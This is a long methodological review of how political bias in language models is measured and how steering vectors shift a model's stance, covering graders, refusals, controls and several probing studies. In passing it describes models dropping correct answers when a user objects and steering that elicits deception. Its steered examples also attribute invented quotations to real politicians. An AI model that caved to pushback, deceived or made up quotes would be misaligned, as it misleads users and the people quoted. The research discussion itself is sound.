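Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides on 150 topics, such as requests for essays defending a Democratic and a Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97 per cent of pairs, Grok 4 on 96, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94, GPT-5 on 89 and Llama 4 on 66. These scores are not fully comparable, because the Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts (standing instructions from the developer), while Gemini and GPT-5 ran without. The test also mostly concerned US politics and covered only single replies, not longer conversations.

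In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes the model as substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives. In July, Anthropic found Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 on bias and integrity. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic announced on 14 October that three newer Claude models had scored 99 per cent for even-handedness. The site found no pair count, grader or margin of error for that figure. In its own test of 36 pairs, two of those models were even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. A score of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 82 to 98 per cent, so the test is too small to confirm Anthropic's figure.

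These evaluations score even-handedness, which falls whichever side the model favours, so the score doesn't show whether a vector moved the model left or right. To measure steering, the researcher has to rate the answers for each side separately and subtract one rating from the other. If the unsteered model argues equally well for and against a $15 minimum wage, and the steered model argues much better against it, the change in that difference gives both the size and the direction of the shift.

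### Can the rater be trusted?

A language model rates stance well when it is asked a narrow question. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 classify free-text answers as agreeing with a proposition, disagreeing with it, or doing neither. Two of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand, and GPT-4 matched their labels on 99 per cent of Mistral's answers and all of GPT-3.5's.

Raters agree less about even-handedness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92 per cent of Anthropic's pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent. Because most pairs pass, raters would often agree by chance. Two raters who each passed 90 per cent of pairs at random would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The agreement rates also don't show differences in the raters' criteria. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the Claude grader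 appears to give more weight than GPT-5 to whether the two answers match in substance and presentation. According to its documentation, Anthropic's code converts each grader's probability into a yes or no at 0.5, so a pair at 0.51 counts the same as one at 0.99.

Human raters' own politics can affect their judgments, so it is useful to have raters from both sides. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. This agreement makes it less likely that the perceived slant only reflects one side's politics.

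Searching the text for keywords takes fewer resources than using a rater, but it fails in predictable ways. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied models that abandon correct answers when a user objects. A keyword search underestimated how often this happened by 18 to 24 percentage points, because a reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains the correct answer, "Mars". The researchers switched to a model rater, but their code first looked for the word "CORRECT" in its verdicts, so it counted every "INCORRECT" as correct. The same error can occur in a political test, since "disagree" contains "agree".

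### Counting the answers that don't count

Refusals and balanced answers can make a stance appear to move when it hasn't. Suppose an unsteered model gives 40 left-wing answers, 40 right-wing answers and 20 refusals to 100 questions. Steering makes it refuse 20 of the questions that previously got left-wing answers and changes nothing else. The right-wing share of the remaining answers rises from 50 to 67 per cent, although the model hasn't switched sides on any question. A researcher who drops refusals and balanced answers without reporting them would record this as a rightward shift.

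A test should also separate the kinds of answer it counts as invalid. Röttger and colleagues examined 100 unusable answers and found that only 6 per cent were refusals. In 63 per cent, the model argued both sides, and in 22 per cent it argued one side without picking an option. Steering could change the expressed stance by turning a balanced answer into a one-sided one, but a test that counts both as invalid would not detect the change.

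### Controls for a steering claim

Even a good measure shows only that the answers changed. Each control in the table either rules out a different explanation for the change or helps establish how much the change matters.

| Control | What the researcher does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Adds random directions of the same length as the stance vector | Any disturbance of that size would have the same effect |
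| Shuffled labels | Rebuilds the vector after assigning "left" and "right" at random | The procedure finds an effect even in meaningless labels |
| Held-out issues and wordings | Builds the vector without the minimum wage, then tests it there in several phrasings | The vector works only on the questions used to build it |
| A range of strengths, both signs | Adds and subtracts the vector at small and large α | The result depends on one lucky setting, or both signs push the same way |
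| Share moving the wrong way | Reports how many answers moved against the intended direction | A few large shifts account for the average |
| Prompting | Asks the unsteered model to take the same view | An instruction would have done the job as well |

A steering vector can seem to change a model's stance when it has only damaged the model's ability to answer. Suppose a model supports left-wing policies on 80 per cent of questions, and a strong vector makes it answer at random. Its support falls to 50 per cent, so the vector seems to have moved it 30 points to the right. Adding a random vector of the same length would cause a similar fall, and so would subtracting the original vector, which should have moved the model left.

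Shuffled labels are a stricter control than random vectors. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, and a random vector mostly misses those directions. A vector built from the same political texts with shuffled labels comes from real activations, so it is more likely to disturb the model the way the stance vector does. Averaging with shuffled labels produces a short vector, so the researcher has to scale it up to the stance vector's length.

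### When a third of the answers move the wrong way

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-answer questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes, including political ones. For each set, they built difference-in-means vectors from 250 examples and measured the change in logit difference on 500 others. They also tried seven kinds of contrastive prompt, which combined instructions, worked examples and an answer already filled in.

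Vectors from all seven kinds of prompt moved the model in the intended direction on average, and no kind was clearly best. But about a third of individual answers moved the wrong way, ranging from 3 per cent in some sets of questions to 50 per cent, no better than chance, in others. Vectors for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, even though they worked about equally well, so a vector that works may not be the model's only direction for that behaviour.

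The best clue to whether a vector would work was how well the differences within the contrastive pairs agreed. The study measured this agreement as the cosine similarity between the steering vector v and each pair's difference dᵢ. For example, the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to (1, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.98 with that average. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same average, but each has a cosine of only 0.32 with it, so the vector describes neither pair well. Sets of questions with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

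A second clue was how far apart the positive and negative activations lay along the vector, relative to their spread:

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the means of the two groups' positions along the vector, and σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances of those positions. A researcher can compute both quantities for a political contrast before steering, using the texts from which the vector is built. The evidence for them comes from one older model tested on multiple-choice questions, and the study did not compare the vectors with random ones of equal length.

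### Would a prompt have done better?

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with role instructions on 50 behaviours. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 with difference-in-means vectors, each built from five positive and five negative prompts combined with 20 questions, and tested each behaviour on 1,000 prompts. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100. The average scores for showing the intended behaviour were:

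| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did slightly better on traits and much worse when the model had to act as a particular kind of person or a named individual. Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can shift a disposition but can't supply knowledge. None of the 50 behaviours was a left-wing or right-wing stance, and it isn't clear which group such a stance would belong to. Support for a higher minimum wage might work like a disposition, while "argue like a Republican senator" is closer to a persona.

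Steering also produced less relevant and less coherent text than prompting. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting, and coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages cover all trials, so they may include steering strengths that nobody would choose in practice. As strength increased, the intended behaviour grew stronger and then faded, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. Bas and Novak acknowledge that the rater may also have given caricatures high scores.

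Bas and Novak's paper is weak evidence against the 2025 reliability study. It found that the separation between positive and negative examples didn't predict steering success (r = −0.045), but it measured separation by the raw size of the gap. d′ divides the gap by the spread, and neither measures how well the pairs agree in direction. A large gap can come from differences that point in many directions. The paper also describes its measure in two ways, once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores.

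*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) compared prompting with steering in summaries of news articles, chats and scientific papers. It tested thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, at steering strengths from −5 to 5. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the smallest Llama model's news summaries averaged −0.08 with a neutral prompt and no steering. An instruction to be positive raised the average to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally strong, and prompting hardly affected quality. Using both gave the most control, with the best balance between control and quality at moderate strengths.

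Beyond a strength of 2, the models began to invent facts that fitted the steered sentiment, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with it. Steering for sentiment led models to invent facts more than steering for readability did, and the paper attributes this to sentiment depending more on content. Political stance also depends on content, so researchers should check the facts in a steered argument even when it reads fluently.

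### A direction that disappeared under testing

Aamir and Bin Adil asked whether a model's activation shows that it is about to give in to an objection. Their September 2026 study used trivia questions, but its protocol would suit a political vector. They questioned Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, replied to each answer with an objection such as "Are you sure?", and recorded the activation just before the second response. The models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 41.8 and 43.1 per cent of cases respectively. The researchers then used differences in means to look for a direction that separated these cases from those in which the model kept its answer.

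A direction's score is how often it ranks a random case of giving in above a random case of standing firm, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a pilot with 52 cases from 13 questions, the direction scored 0.81 on the cases used to build it and 0.53 on questions not used to build it.

This happens because an activation has so many coordinates. Let x be the activation in one of the n cases of giving in. The average for that group contains x/n, so the dot product of x with the direction includes x · x/n, which is always positive. Cases of standing firm get a corresponding negative term. With 1,536 coordinates and only 26 cases on each side, these terms can separate the groups even if the labels mean nothing. A new case has no such term because it isn't included in either average. A political vector built from 50 pairs in a model with 4,096 coordinates can produce the same error.

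The researchers hold out all the cases from one question at a time, because cases that share a question are nearly duplicates. They repeat the analysis 20 times with shuffled labels. They also run the same code on a distinction they know is present, whether the prompt contains an objection. Before seeing the result, they set the passing mark at 0.70 and require the score to be more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average.

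| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on held-out questions | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Two standard deviations above shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Score for the known distinction | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Qwen's direction barely beat shuffled labels, Llama's didn't beat them, and both fell far short of 0.70. The researchers therefore followed the rules they had set and didn't test whether intervening on the direction changed the models' behaviour.

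The null result covers only two very small models, one position in the text and linear directions. It also doesn't prove that the vectors would have failed to steer, since Sadeghi and Becker found that the directions that classify best often don't steer best. The known distinction was also easy, so a perfect score on it shows that the code works, but not that the method would detect a subtle one. A political version could add a harder check, such as distinguishing speeches by moderate and committed members of the same party, and hold out whole issues instead of single questions.

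## Does steering change the politics of what a model writes?

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) ran the fullest test of political steering in open-ended writing, in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*. They built a direction from politicians' names, checked it on news outlets, and used it to steer essays on issues that played no part in building it.

### A direction built from 552 names

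Kim and colleagues used the names of everyone who served in the 116th US Congress (2019 to 2021), plus the president. They asked the model for a statement by each politician, began the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that", and recorded the activation of every attention head. The model hadn't yet written any of the statement, so the prompts differed in little besides the name.

They then trained ridge regression probes to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists compute from roll-call votes. Politicians who vote alike get similar scores, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The models were Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and Vicuna 7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Each model has 1,024 attention heads, and the researchers trained a separate probe for each head. They trained on half the politicians, tested on the other half, and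 then swapped the halves.

They measured success by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and actual scores put the politicians in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The last column of the table shows how the same probes did on news outlets.

| Model | Best single head | Average of the 32 best heads | News outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.798 |
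| Mistral 7B | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.861 | 0.885 | 0.720 |

Non-linear probes did about as well on the politicians, with correlations between 0.838 and 0.872 for the best heads, so a linear direction seems to capture most of what the heads contain about these scores. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the best heads reached about 0.15, far below the real correlations. The shuffled result is above zero because it comes from the best of 1,024 probes, and some will correlate with the scores by chance.

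### How much of this is party membership?

Democrats and Republicans in Congress vote so differently that their scores hardly overlap. A model could therefore do well on this test using only each politician's party. Kim and colleagues don't report correlations within each party in the paper or its appendix. The following calculation is my own estimate of what they might be.

Suppose the parties are equal in size and every Democrat scores to the left of every Republican. Rank all the politicians from left to right on a scale from 0 to 1. The Democrats' average rank is 0.25, the Republicans' is 0.75, and the variance of all the ranks is 1/12. Now take a prediction that consists only of a party label, 0 or 1. Its standard deviation is 1/2 and its covariance with the ranks is 1/8, so the rank correlation is

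ρ = (1/8) / (1/2 × √(1/12)) = 0.866

A bare party label would thus match the best results in the table almost exactly. But a probe gives each politician a continuous score, so it has to put the members of each party in some order. If it separates the parties perfectly and orders their members at random, the covariance between predicted and actual ranks comes only from the gap between the party averages. It is 0.25² = 1/16, and

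ρ = (1/16) / (1/12) = 0.75

If the rank correlation within each party is r instead of zero, this becomes

ρ = 0.75 + 0.25r

The results for 32 heads, 0.864 to 0.885, then imply an r of 0.46 to 0.54, and those for single heads imply 0.38 to 0.44. So the probes capture some of the ordering within parties, but much less than a correlation of 0.87 suggests. The estimate assumes that the probes separate Democrats from Republicans completely. If they don't, party accounts for less of the correlation and the true r is higher.

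The paper's other checks don't settle this. The best heads explained 82 to 83 per cent of the variance in the scores, but party alone would explain 90 per cent if the party averages were 0.9 apart and the standard deviation within each party were 0.15. Kim and colleagues also replaced each score y with sin(10y) to test whether probes could fit an arbitrary label, and the correlation dropped to about 0.55. Party could help predict these new values too, since a Democrat's score of −0.4 becomes 0.76 and a Republican's score of 0.5 becomes −0.96.

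Nourji (2026) provides more direct evidence in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeating the probing on Llama 2 and two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The best heads reached 0.854, 0.881 and 0.833. As a control, Nourji asked the models only to spell each politician's name backwards. Probes trained on those activations still reached 0.771, 0.682 and 0.692. These values are close to or below the 0.75 that party alone would give, which fits the idea that a politician's name is enough for the models to represent their party. Asking for a political statement raises the scores, perhaps because the activations then also capture some of the ordering within parties. Nourji concludes that researchers still need to run analyses that control for party.

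### From politicians to news outlets

Kim and colleagues tested the probes on 400 US news outlets to check whether the models had just memorised DW-NOMINATE scores, in which case the probes would work only on politicians. They asked each model for a statement from a news source, began the answer with the outlet's name, and applied the existing probes without further training. They compared the results with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, where groups of three analysts, one each from the left, centre and right, rate articles.

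The correlations were 0.72 to 0.80, so the direction isn't confined to Congress. But the calculation above uses only ranks, so here too a score that put every outlet in the correct half of the list and ordered each half at random would get 0.75. The models may encode little more than which outlets have a left-wing or right-wing reputation.

The researchers also applied the probes to essays as the models wrote them. In the examples they show, passages defending a woman's right to decide about her own body scored as liberal, and passages describing abortion as ending a human life scored as conservative. They left systematic evaluation for later work.

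It is hard to decide which score counts as neutral when using the probes this way. Unsteered essays averaged slightly to the right of zero in all three models, with Mistral furthest right at 0.143. In the steering experiment, however, a rater placed the same models' unsteered text to the left of centre. The prompts were different, which may explain the conflict. But training a probe to rank politicians does not ensure that neutral prose scores exactly zero, so the probe is better suited to comparing two texts than to judging which side of the centre one text is on.

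### Steering 1,134 essays

To steer, Kim and colleagues changed the activation x of each chosen head at every token the model wrote:

x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is the probe's weights and σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations. A positive α pushes the text to the political right. The formula uses the fitted weights without rescaling them to length 1, so α is on a different scale again.

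The prompt contained a request for a statement about an issue and the first words of the answer, "I believe that", which encourage the model to take a position instead of surveying both sides. The nine issues were free speech, climate change, abortion, gun control, trust in science, immigration, LGBTQ+ rights, same-sex marriage and the regulation of social media. Each of the three models wrote one essay for every combination of issue, number of heads (six values from 16 to 96) and strength (seven values from −30 to 30), for a total of 1,134 essays.

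GPT-4o rated the essays on a seven-point scale of political slant. As a check, three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans rated 21 of the essays, and their average agreed closely with GPT-4o's ratings (an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). All 21 essays came from Llama 2, so the check is weaker evidence that GPT-4o rated the other two models' essays accurately. The rating prompt put "strongly liberal" at 7, but higher numbers in the results mean more conservative, so the researchers presumably reversed the scale.

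Stronger rightward steering went with more conservative essays in all three models. When the researchers steered 64, 80 or 96 heads, the correlation between steering strength (α) and slant was 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. These were the most favourable settings, because steering more heads worked better. Squaring the correlations suggests that steering strength accounts for roughly 37 per cent of the variation in slant in Llama 2, 16 per cent in Mistral and 15 per cent in Vicuna. The rest comes from the issue, the number of heads and other differences between essays.

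Steering was most reliable on immigration and abortion and least reliable on free speech and trust in science, though the correlation was positive for all nine issues. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because people hold a wider range of positions on immigration and abortion. On some issues, such as gun control, steering left also made the essays longer.

This is good evidence that the vector affects political content. Damage to the model would be unlikely to push the text left at one sign and right at the other. The vector also came from politicians' names, so its training prompts couldn't have given it the wording of the nine issues. But Kim and colleagues did not steer with random vectors of the same size or compare steering with an instruction to write as a conservative. An instruction might have worked better, as it did for most personas in Bas and Novak's experiments.

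### When the text breaks down

For every model, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40 per cent of the essays coherent and comprehensive when the steering strength was below −30 or above 30. At −50, Mistral's essay on abortion ended by repeating "or are not able to work" over and over.

Essays within the range could also contradict themselves. At a strength of 20, Llama 2 wrote a statement on same-sex marriage that first supported everyone's freedom to marry a person of their choice, regardless of gender, then said that marriage should be between a man and a woman and that the government should not have to recognise any other kind. A rater asked only for the overall slant would probably call this statement conservative, even though it contains both positions. A measure of stance should therefore record contradictions separately from overall slant.

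The effect of steering also depended heavily on the layer. In Llama 2, steering heads in layers 1 to 21 gave a correlation of 0.540 between strength and slant, compared with −0.022 for layers 22 to 32. Yet one of the ten heads that best predicted the politicians' scores was in layer 26, with a correlation of 0.840. The later heads contain information about political position, but steering them has almost no effect on the essays. Lee and colleagues warn about this gap between reading a concept and controlling it.

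### The same position for different reasons

A steered model might just repeat stock left-wing and right-wing opinions about abortion that it learned in training. To test for this, Kim and colleagues chose two events from after Llama 2's training data ended: the ADVANCE Act, a US law supporting nuclear energy, and the 2023 United Auto Workers strike. They gave the model a list of neutral facts about each event and generated 21 essays per event across the usual seven steering strengths. The correlations between strength and slant were 0.479 and 0.470. With 21 essays, a correlation must exceed about 0.43 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so both results are narrowly significant.

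Steering changed the model's position on the strike. When steered left, the model praised the workers' solidarity and called their demands important. When steered right, it wrote a single sentence calling the strike unnecessary and the demands excessive.

On the ADVANCE Act, the model supported the law whether it was steered left or right. The leftward essay emphasised the climate crisis and its effect on marginalised communities, and the rightward one emphasised energy security and the danger of depending on Russia and China. Kim and colleagues see this as a strength, because real liberals and conservatives may back the same law for different reasons. The example also shows that a slant rating can move when the expressed stance stays the same. To find out how often steering changes the stance, a researcher would have to ask the rater separately whether each essay supports the law.

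### A direction built from congressional tweets

Tam started from politicians' tweets instead of their names, using 190,491 tweets posted by sitting members of Congress between September 2016 and February 2023. When asked directly, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct named the right party for 64.4 per cent of the tweets.

The probes detected party much better than the difference in means did. The measure is AUC (area under the curve), which here is how often a random Republican tweet scores higher than a random Democratic one. At layer 18, the probe's direction had an AUC of 0.945, compared with 0.715 for the difference in means. Tam's more cautious figure for the probe is 0.935, from five-fold cross-validation, in which the researcher splits the tweets into five parts and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four.

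Even 0.935 may be too high for politicians the probe has not seen. Congress has 535 voting members, so a typical author probably contributed hundreds of tweets, and Tam doesn't mention keeping each author's tweets together when splitting the data. If an author's tweets appeared in both the training and test data, the probe could learn that author's slogans, home state or favourite hashtags and use them to identify the party. Holding out whole authors, as Aamir and Bin Adil held out whole questions, would prevent this.

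The gap between 0.945 for the probe and 0.715 for the difference in means shows only that the difference in means is a worse direction for telling the parties apart. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship has more than one dimension in the model, but the probe's weights are also a single direction, and projecting the activations onto it is enough to reach 0.945. A one-dimensional concept can produce such a gap if other properties of the tweets vary along the same line, as in the example of position and formality. The gap also doesn't show which direction steers better. Sadeghi and Becker often found that a direction nearer the difference in means steered more strongly, and Tam steered only with the probe.

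### Reversals and invented quotations

Tam chose layer 18 for steering because the partisan direction was already stable there and enough layers remained for the change to affect the output. Tam had the model complete 150 openings on contested subjects, such as "Medicare for All would", and reports three patterns: the position reversed, the manner changed, or the model invented statements by real people.

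The table classifies the example completions that Tam prints for four policies. Tam reports neither a slant score nor how many of the 150 completions changed position.

| Opening | Steered left | Steered right | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | Supports | Opposes | Opposes |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | Supports | Opposes | Mixed |
| Repealing Obamacare would | Opposes | Opposes | Opposes |
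| Packing the Supreme Court would be | Opposes | Mixed | Opposes |

Only the first two examples reverse as intended. On the Supreme Court, steering moved the model the wrong way, if anything. When steered left, it attributed to Barack Obama the view that expanding the court would be a "grave threat" to democracy. When steered right, it called the idea a power grab by Trump, but then argued that a law raising the number of justices to 13 would be constitutional. If two of four chosen examples don't reverse as intended, a reader can't assume that the other 146 mostly do. A proper score would report how often the position moved as intended, how often it moved the opposite way and how often it didn't move, each as a share of openings.

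The invented quotations are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use such a vector. At the lowest strength in the experiment, the rightward answer on Medicare for All quoted Representative Mo Brooks predicting a tax increase of 20 to 30 per cent. Tam could find no source for the statements in these completions. The speakers were real and usually belonged to the side Tam was steering towards, which makes the quotations look credible. Other completions attributed statements to doctors, such as Anthony Fauci on the left and Marc Siegel on the right.

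Steering may not be the cause of the false quotations. A small model continuing half a sentence may often imitate a news article and make up quotations. When Tam removed the partisan direction, the completion about the Supreme Court still had an invented byline for the legal commentator Jonathan Turley, with a date and time. The printed examples don't include unsteered completions (α = 0). Comparing the number of false quotations with and without steering would show how many steering adds.

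Steering also changed the model's answers to some questions with no obvious political content. Asked for the best places in the US to move to, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Its answers about home energy were nearly the same in both directions. The change in recommended cities is an off-target effect if the vector is meant only for policy positions, although a researcher studying cultural associations might find it useful.

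### Why removing the direction doesn't make the text neutral

To remove a direction u of length 1 from an activation h, a researcher subtracts the component of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

In Tam's examples, this sometimes worked. The model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a plain description of a senator from Vermont, whereas rightward steering had produced "the radical left". But it also wrote that Medicare for All was a step back for patients and doctors, which is a conservative argument, and that there would be a public health crisis if Congress repealed Obamacare. Tam describes the remaining lean on the Supreme Court as left-wing too, but the printed completion opposes court-packing, a position more common among Republicans.

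Tam offers three possible explanations. The model's general lean may be spread across its parameters, the probe may have found only one of several directions that encode partisanship, or later layers may restore what layer 18 lost.

A simpler possibility is that zero isn't the neutral point. Suppose Democratic tweets average 1 along u and Republican tweets average 3. The midpoint is 2, but removing the component sets every activation to 0, which is further left than the average Democrat. To aim for the middle, the researcher would use

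h′ = h − (h · u − m)u

where m is the midpoint, here 2. This would not help with a lean that lies outside u, but comparing the two versions would show how much of the remaining lean comes from a badly placed zero.

### Does the model tailor its politics to the user?

Tam also claims that the model infers the user's party and gives answers to match, but the experiments don't test this because none of them involves a user with political views. The probe detects the party of someone whose tweet the model is reading, and the steering experiments change the activations directly while the prompt stays the same.

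Researchers could test the claim by asking a model the same question after different introductions, such as one from a user who volunteers for Democratic campaigns and one from a user who volunteers for Republican campaigns. If Tam is right, the activations should differ along the partisan direction, the answers should differ in the same way, and removing the difference along that direction should bring the answers closer together. The last step is needed because the direction might reflect the user's politics without affecting the answer, like the later attention heads in Llama 2.

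### Labelling bias, voting and rewriting

A vector that changes essays might also change how a model performs other political tasks. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) used Kim and colleagues' method to steer Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three such tasks.

In the first test, the models labelled 240 statements as liberal, neutral or conservative. GPT-4o mini had written the statements as if they came from 40 members of Congress, on six issues including abortion and military aid to Ukraine. Llama 2 labelled most of them conservative when steered left and nearly all of them liberal when steered right. Qwen mostly followed the same pattern, but Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite, labelling more statements liberal when steered left.

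Zhang reports correlations between steering strength and the average label that range from −0.99 to 0.94, depending on the model and the number of heads. Each is based on only seven averages, one per strength, so the five of the fifteen correlations that fall between about −0.75 and 0.75 could easily be due to chance. A high correlation also doesn't show that the labels changed much, because a tiny but steady drift would give a value near 1 too. Zhang codes conservative as −2 and liberal as 2, which should make Llama 2's correlations positive, but the paper reports them as negative.

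Zhang's explanation is that a model steered left judges everything from its new position, so moderate statements look conservative. But the prompt ends with "The statement is", so steering may instead make one label more likely as the next word. Conservative writers often use "liberal" as a criticism, so a vector that makes text more conservative could make the word "liberal" more probable whatever the statement says. Adding statements about the weather would help to separate the two explanations. If the steered model called those liberal too, steering would have changed its choice of word rather than its judgement of political content.

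The second task asked whether a liberal or a conservative would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, in 40 wordings. For the liberal, all three models almost always chose Biden at every steering strength. For the conservative, steering Llama 2 to the right made it choose Biden more often, while Llama 3.1 moved towards Trump as expected and Qwen hardly changed. Zhang suggests that voting may depend on different internal directions from political discussion, or that training the models to give acceptable answers made them harder to steer.

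I think the wording of the question explains much of this. The prompt states the voter's ideology and begins the answer with "The person would most likely vote for", so the model is predicting somebody else's vote. A well-informed conservative would also predict that a liberal votes for Biden. A vector that changed only the model's stance should not change that prediction, so a good stance vector would produce a flat result. Llama 2's shift towards Biden for the conservative voter is harder to explain this way and looks like an error caused by steering. Asking the model which candidate it would recommend, with no persona, would better test whether the direction affects electoral preferences.

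Zhang returned to the result in a later thesis with the same main title, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026). The thesis adds that the persona may fix the model's political state too firmly for steering to change it. Zhang also acknowledges that a direction built from politicians' names probably mixes ideology with party and with recognition of the politicians themselves, and argues that the direction's success on other tasks shows that models have fused the three. But information about the two parties' reputations could account for much of that success, so the results don't show that the direction captures ideology apart from party.

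The third task is the closest to ordinary writing. Llama 2 had to rewrite the 240 statements to be politically neutral, and GPT-5 then judged the slant of the results. The rewritten statements leaned further left at a strength of −30 and further right at 30 than they did without steering. One original statement supported both privacy and safety for students in a debate about transgender rights. Without steering, the model wrote about balancing privacy and inclusion. It added a reference to "systemic oppression and discrimination" when steered left, while steering it right made it put more weight on privacy and then become incoherent.

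So steering can override an explicit request for neutrality, at least in Llama 2 at a high strength. Zhang excluded strengths of −30 and 30 from the voting task because they often produced unreadable text, but used only those two and zero in the rewriting task. Repeating the rewriting task at −10 and 10 would show whether the slant appears while the model still writes coherently.

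## Is there one left-right direction or several?

Kim and colleagues could summarise American politicians with one direction partly because, in Congress, a member's views on taxes usually predict their views on abortion and immigration. Elsewhere, left-wing views on one issue can go with right-wing views on another. Hu and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, give the example of France's National Front, which many people call far right although the Political Compass website describes its economic policies as left-leaning. An individual voter may also want both a higher minimum wage and tighter limits on abortion.

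A single left-right vector can't move a model to the right on economic issues without also moving it on social ones. Suppose an activation has an economic coordinate and a social coordinate, with negative values for left. If the left texts average (−1, −1) and the right texts average (1, 1), the steering vector is the difference, (2, 2). A researcher who adds this vector to make the model oppose a $15 minimum wage also moves it just as far to the right on abortion. To avoid this, the researcher needs a separate vector for each dimension and has to check that each vector changes only its own dimension.

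### Four dimensions

Hu and colleagues took their four dimensions from 8values, an online political quiz.

| Dimension | Left pole | Right pole | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Jobs, taxes, banking |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | World affairs, immigration, foreign policy, politics |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Civil rights, voting rights, guns, abortion, free speech |
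| Society | Progress | Tradition | Technology, religion, education, culture, LGBTQ issues |

GPT-4o used news headlines to generate about 10,000 statements on the 17 topics. The researchers told it to pretend to be an assistant with a given leaning who supports a particular idea, such as progressive taxation or deregulation. They then built vectors with all three standard formulas for eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

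The labels fit some topics badly. American left-wingers generally want stricter gun laws, but a statement that the state should restrict guns sounds like support for authority, which this scheme puts on the right. The word "regulation" appears in the lists of ideas for both the economic left and the civil right. A vector could therefore link economic equality with civil authority partly because the two sets of statements share vocabulary.

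### What the angles between the vectors show

In Llama 3 8B, the principal-component vectors for economic equality and civil authority had a cosine similarity of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. Hu and colleagues take this drop as evidence that the model confuses left-wing and right-wing concepts in its early layers and separates them later.

The 0.85 is hard to interpret because left and right statements overlap almost completely in the early layers. The first principal component there may capture something unrelated to politics that varies in both sets, such as length. The overlap also makes it hard to tell which end of the component is left. If one sign were reversed, the same result would link equality with liberty, as an ordinary left-right direction would.

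The −0.17 is more informative. Since liberty is the opposite of authority, it implies a cosine of 0.17 between the two left-wing vectors, equality and liberty. Imagine that each consists of a shared left-wing part g and a part s of its own, all at right angles to one another. If the two vectors have the same length, then

cosine = |g|² / (|g|² + |s|²)

so the shared part would make up 17 per cent of each vector's squared length. On this reading, the model has a weak general left-right direction and larger directions for particular kinds of issue. However, this is one pair of vectors in one model, and the steering experiments on full answers used layers 15 to 25, not layer 28.

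The vectors might also differ because of topic. The economic statements concern taxes and banking, while the civil ones concern guns and free speech, so the two contrasts use different words even if the model has only one underlying ideology. Comparing a vector built from the tax statements with one built from the banking statements would help tell these explanations apart. If those two were as dissimilar as the economic and civil vectors, subject matter would explain the difference better than the four dimensions do.

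### Recognising new statements

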